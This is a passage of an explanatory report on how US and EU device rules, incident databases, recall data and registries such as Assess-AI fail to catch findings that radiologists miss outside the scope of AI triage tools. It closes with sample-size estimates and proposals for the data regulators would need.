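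But the manufacturer doesn't have to report an injury if someone qualified to make a medical judgment could reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to it. The company's doctor could conclude this because the statement of use names only pneumothorax and the radiologist had to read the whole image anyway. That conclusion would be hard to challenge unless the radiologist said that the missing flag had influenced the reading.

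### Whether EU law requires a report

The MDR requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, "directly or indirectly" to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. "Indirectly" matters for diagnostic software, which harms patients mainly through clinicians' decisions. But the event must first qualify as an incident, and the MDR defines user error more narrowly than US rules do.

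| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Not in this case, unless the marketing promised more | Not in this case, for the same reason |
| User error | Covered if it may have contributed to death or serious injury | Covered if it is "due to ergonomic features" |
| Poor labelling or instructions | Covered | Covered, as inadequate information from the manufacturer |
| Hospitals' duty to report | Deaths and serious injuries | None under the MDR, though national law may add one |

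A worklist that shows the same blank for an analysed scan and an unanalysed one could count as an ergonomic problem, but a radiologist's lapse of attention probably wouldn't. In the EU, the better argument for treating a miss as an incident is that the manufacturer supplied inadequate information, especially if the instructions never explained that the tool checks only for pneumothorax. A manufacturer with clear instructions could reasonably decide that no incident had occurred.

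EU manufacturers also have to look for problems themselves. They need a surveillance plan, and for class IIb devices they must update a safety report at least once a year. Their clinical follow-up plan must aim to identify systematic misuse. Treating the whole image as normal because the device flagged nothing could well be systematic misuse, so a notified body has a legal basis for asking about it. The MDR doesn't specify how a company should measure this, and customer complaints would be a poor source of data.

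### Why nobody may connect the miss to the tool

When the CT scan reveals the man's cancer, a radiologist may look at the old X-ray and find the tumour there. The obvious explanation is that a colleague overlooked it. The X-ray has no mark from the triage tool, and after 14 months the first radiologist is unlikely to remember whether the worklist showed a flag. The hospital may record the case as a reading error and never contact the manufacturer. The manufacturer has no reason to investigate either, because its tool gave the correct result.

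Even a thorough investigation of a missed finding might not show whether the tool caused the miss. If radiologists overlook 4% of important out-of-scope findings without the tool and 5% with it, four of every five misses would have happened anyway, and nothing in an individual patient's record would identify the one the tool caused. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with software that predicts risk. If the software estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from that one case whether the estimate was wrong. The error becomes visible only in a large group of patients, but incident reports describe patients one at a time.

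### What the reports and recalls contain

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE, the FDA's public incident database, for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies bacteria and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them (63%).

Image-reading tools hardly appear in Babic and colleagues' data. The American College of Radiology's comments list the six product codes in Harrison.ai's petition. Only one of them, a triage code, is among the 20 codes with any reports in the data, and it has two, one of a malfunction and one of an injury. It isn't plausible that clinicians using these tools had only two reportable problems over that period. Most of the tools were new for much of it, which explains part of the shortage of reports, but under-reporting probably explains more.

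The reports that do exist often lack basic details. None of the 943 reports includes the event's location, 32% have no date for the event, and 73% don't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. The database also doesn't record how often clinicians use each device, so nobody can calculate the rate of events per use.

One report resembles the case of the missed tumour. In January 2019, a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, which analyses CT scans of the heart's arteries. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors found that the result was a false negative. HeartFlow traced the error to an analyst's mistake and reported an injury. Babic and colleagues think the "injury" label was inaccurate because the software was not at fault. But Part 803 doesn't require a software fault, so the company seems to have been right to report it. The case was much easier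 to recognise than an out-of-scope miss because HeartFlow had given an explicit negative result for the condition the patient had.

The review *From model failure to system harm* describes a separate analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% of the reports involved actual harm. The review concludes that such reports show AI devices can play a part in real incidents but can't provide a reliable estimate of how often.

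Recalls are a more serious signal, but they mostly concern defects. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* found that software design was the most common root cause, at 42% of AI device recalls. A company can correct a design fault that makes a tool miss pneumothoraces, but there is no fault to correct when a pneumothorax tool isn't designed to detect tumours.

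*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices and found that companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). For software sold on its own, as most image-reading tools are, companies had recalled 14 of 664 (2.1%). The study also found 179 European safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about corrective action, for 39 of the devices.

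The most common problem among the recalled devices was usage, meaning that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, compared with 31 of the other 872. This is mildly encouraging because it shows that reports can pick up problems in how people use a device. But the researchers counted reports regardless of timing, so some may have followed a recall instead of prompting it. The usage category is also broad, and the researchers don't describe any case in which a clinician misinterpreted the absence of an alert.

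Ren and colleagues' data also suggest that incident reports miss many problems. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report or safety notice. In an overlapping group of devices, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no adverse event reports for 26 of 40 recalled devices. If reports often don't reveal faults serious enough for a recall, they are even less likely to reveal misses that involve no fault.

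European data are even harder to study. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes how researchers had to adapt their searches to each regulator's database, because terminology, device names and search functions differed. They also had to screen records by hand, because the device naming system had no codes for AI. The EU's central database, EUDAMED, is due to include incident reports, but MedDeviceGuide's *Adverse-Event Reporting Compared* lists access to manufacturers' reports as restricted, so outside researchers may gain little from it.

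### Agreement between the tool and the report

Hospitals can also monitor a tool without waiting for an incident, usually by comparing its result with the radiologist's final report. For a tool that detects pneumothorax, the two agree if both indicate a pneumothorax or if neither does.

The American College of Radiology's registry, Assess-AI, automates this comparison. The college told the FDA in December 2025 that software at each site collects the AI results, the final reports and technical details of the images, such as the type of scanner. The software removes patients' identifying information, then sends a limited set of data to the registry, without the images. The registry tracks agreement over time, by software version and by patient group, and compares each site with others across the country. The college reports that 2,321 facilities take part in the underlying data platform, but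 that number includes facilities that use the platform for other purposes.

This is a good way to discover that a tool performs worse after a scanner upgrade, but it would not find the man's tumour. The tool flagged no pneumothorax and the report mentioned none, so the registry would record agreement. The college recommends that experts review cases where the tool and the report disagree, which would not include this one.

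Automation bias can even make a tool look more accurate, because the registry leaves out cases that both the tool and the radiologist miss. In 10,000 chest X-rays, 200 of them with a pneumothorax, a tool with 94% sensitivity flags 188 and misses 12. If radiologists confirm all 188 and find nine of the 12 unaided, the registry records 197 pneumothoraces, and the tool's calculated sensitivity is 95.4%. If radiologists rely on the tool and find only five of the 12, the registry records 193, and the calculated sensitivity rises to 97.4%. The radiologists' detection rates in this example roughly match those in the Nottingham mammography study. The rates for X-rays may differ, but the error would be in the same direction.

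### How hospitals monitor AI in practice

Many hospitals don't make this comparison. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists, six in the United States and ten in Europe, between April and June 2024. Ten weren't monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. The most common method among participants was to manually compare past AI results with reports. Only one described using software to extract diagnoses from the reports.

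The radiologists mainly lacked time and staff for monitoring. Some hospitals had a button for recording whether a radiologist agreed with the AI, but one participant objected that people tend to click it for errors and ignore it for normal scans. Another, who had received no advice on monitoring from the manufacturer, said, "We need to define what an AI adverse event is." Without a definition, a missed tumour on an unflagged X-ray is unlikely to be reported as an AI problem.

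The sample is small, and monitoring may have become more common since the interviews, which took place more than two years ago. But Chow and colleagues chose radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so ordinary departments were probably monitoring less.

### The FDA's request for comment

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources hospitals and companies used, what should trigger a closer investigation, and how people's use of a device affects its performance over time. Respondents could raise out-of-scope findings in answer to the last question.

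In its reply, the American College of Radiology acknowledged that automation bias can affect how often radiologists override a tool. Its proposed measures included missed urgent findings, agreement with reports, error rates in different patient groups and reporting times. None specifically covered findings outside a tool's scope. The college also asked the FDA to count participation in a registry such as Assess-AI towards manufacturers' surveillance commitments, and it later proposed making participation compulsory for tools exempted from 510(k) review. Either step would produce more data on target findings, but a company could participate fully without anyone counting missed tumours.

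The request created no new duties for manufacturers. Four months after the college replied, the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition. The decision kept the review before launch but did not change how tools already on the market are monitored.

### How many scans it would take

Suppose that a regulator wants to know whether a tool raises the share of important out-of-scope findings that radiologists miss from 4% to 5%. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of findings needed in each group, with and without the tool, is

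n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. With 0.04 and 0.05, n is about 6,700. If one scan in ten has such a finding, each group needs about 67,000 scans.

| Rise in the miss rate | Findings needed in each group | Scans needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 4% to 8% | 550 | 5,500 |
| 4% to 6% | 1,860 | 18,600 |
| 4% to 5% | 6,700 | 67,000 |

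A hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year would need eight months to collect 67,000 for each group. One that takes 20,000 would need more than three years, and the manufacturer might well update the software before then. Even the small rise matters, though, because it would mean one more missed finding for every 1,000 scans, or 100 more patients with a missed finding each year at the larger hospital.

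The calculation also depends on knowing which findings the radiologists missed. Other radiologists would have to reread the scans to find out. At one minute each, 134,000 scans would take more than 2,200 hours. Software that compares signed reports with images could reduce the work, but only for findings it can recognise.

A hospital might try to avoid the second reading by counting how often reports mention other findings. If 10% of scans have one and radiologists miss 4% of these findings, 9.6% of reports will mention one. A miss rate of 5% would lower that to 9.5%. Detecting a change this small would take about 1.4 million scans in each group, and a bad flu season could easily hide it.

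Trials are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Lunde and colleagues linked only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices to registered prospective trials, though their table of trial designs lists four of the 34 as retrospective. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a linked trial. The search relied on trial numbers in the FDA's summary pages, so it may have missed trials that began after clearance. But most of the trials it found were too small for this purpose. Only nine had more than 500 participants, and about 50 of 500 chest X-rays would show an important out-of-scope finding.

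### What data regulators would have to require

To find these misses, a regulator would need more than the tool's results and the radiologists' reports.

| Data | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The tool's result for every scan, including silence, with the software version and the conditions switched on | Which scans had no flag, and which the tool never analysed |
| Who saw the result, and whether they saw it before reading the scan | Whether silence could have influenced the reader |
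| Important findings in the final report, from a fixed list that goes beyond the tool's targets | What readers found |
| A second reading of a random sample of unflagged scans, with any later CT results and cancer diagnoses | What readers missed |
| The same information for similar scans read without the tool | How many misses would have happened anyway |

Hospitals already hold much of the information in the first three rows. Assess-AI collects final reports, so the college could extend it to other findings without building a new system. The second readings would take more work, but hospitals could share it. To detect a doubling of the miss rate, 20 hospitals would each have to reread about 550 scans, which would take each hospital roughly nine hours. In practice, they would have to reread somewhat more scans because miss rates vary between hospitals.

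The hardest part of monitoring after approval is finding a comparison group. Once a hospital runs a tool on every chest X-ray, it has no similar scans read without the tool, and switching the tool off could delay care for patients with a pneumothorax. Regulators could avoid this by requiring data from hospitals that introduce the tool at different times, preferably in random order. Hospitals still waiting for the tool would serve as the comparison, and no hospital would have to give up a tool it already used.

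The FDA could include such a study in the special controls for triage tools, because US law allows those controls to include post-market surveillance and patient registries. It can also order surveillance of individual class II devices, but one of the main grounds is that a device's failure would be likely to have serious consequences. That ground again fits false negatives better than out-of-scope findings. In the EU, a notified body could ask for the study under the duty to look for systematic misuse.

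Both systems could also make individual reports more useful. When a hospital investigates a missed finding on an image, it could record whether AI analysed the image, what the tool was approved to find and what the reader saw. Investigators would then no longer have to reconstruct the worklist from memory 14 months later, though the record wouldn't prove that the tool had contributed to the miss.
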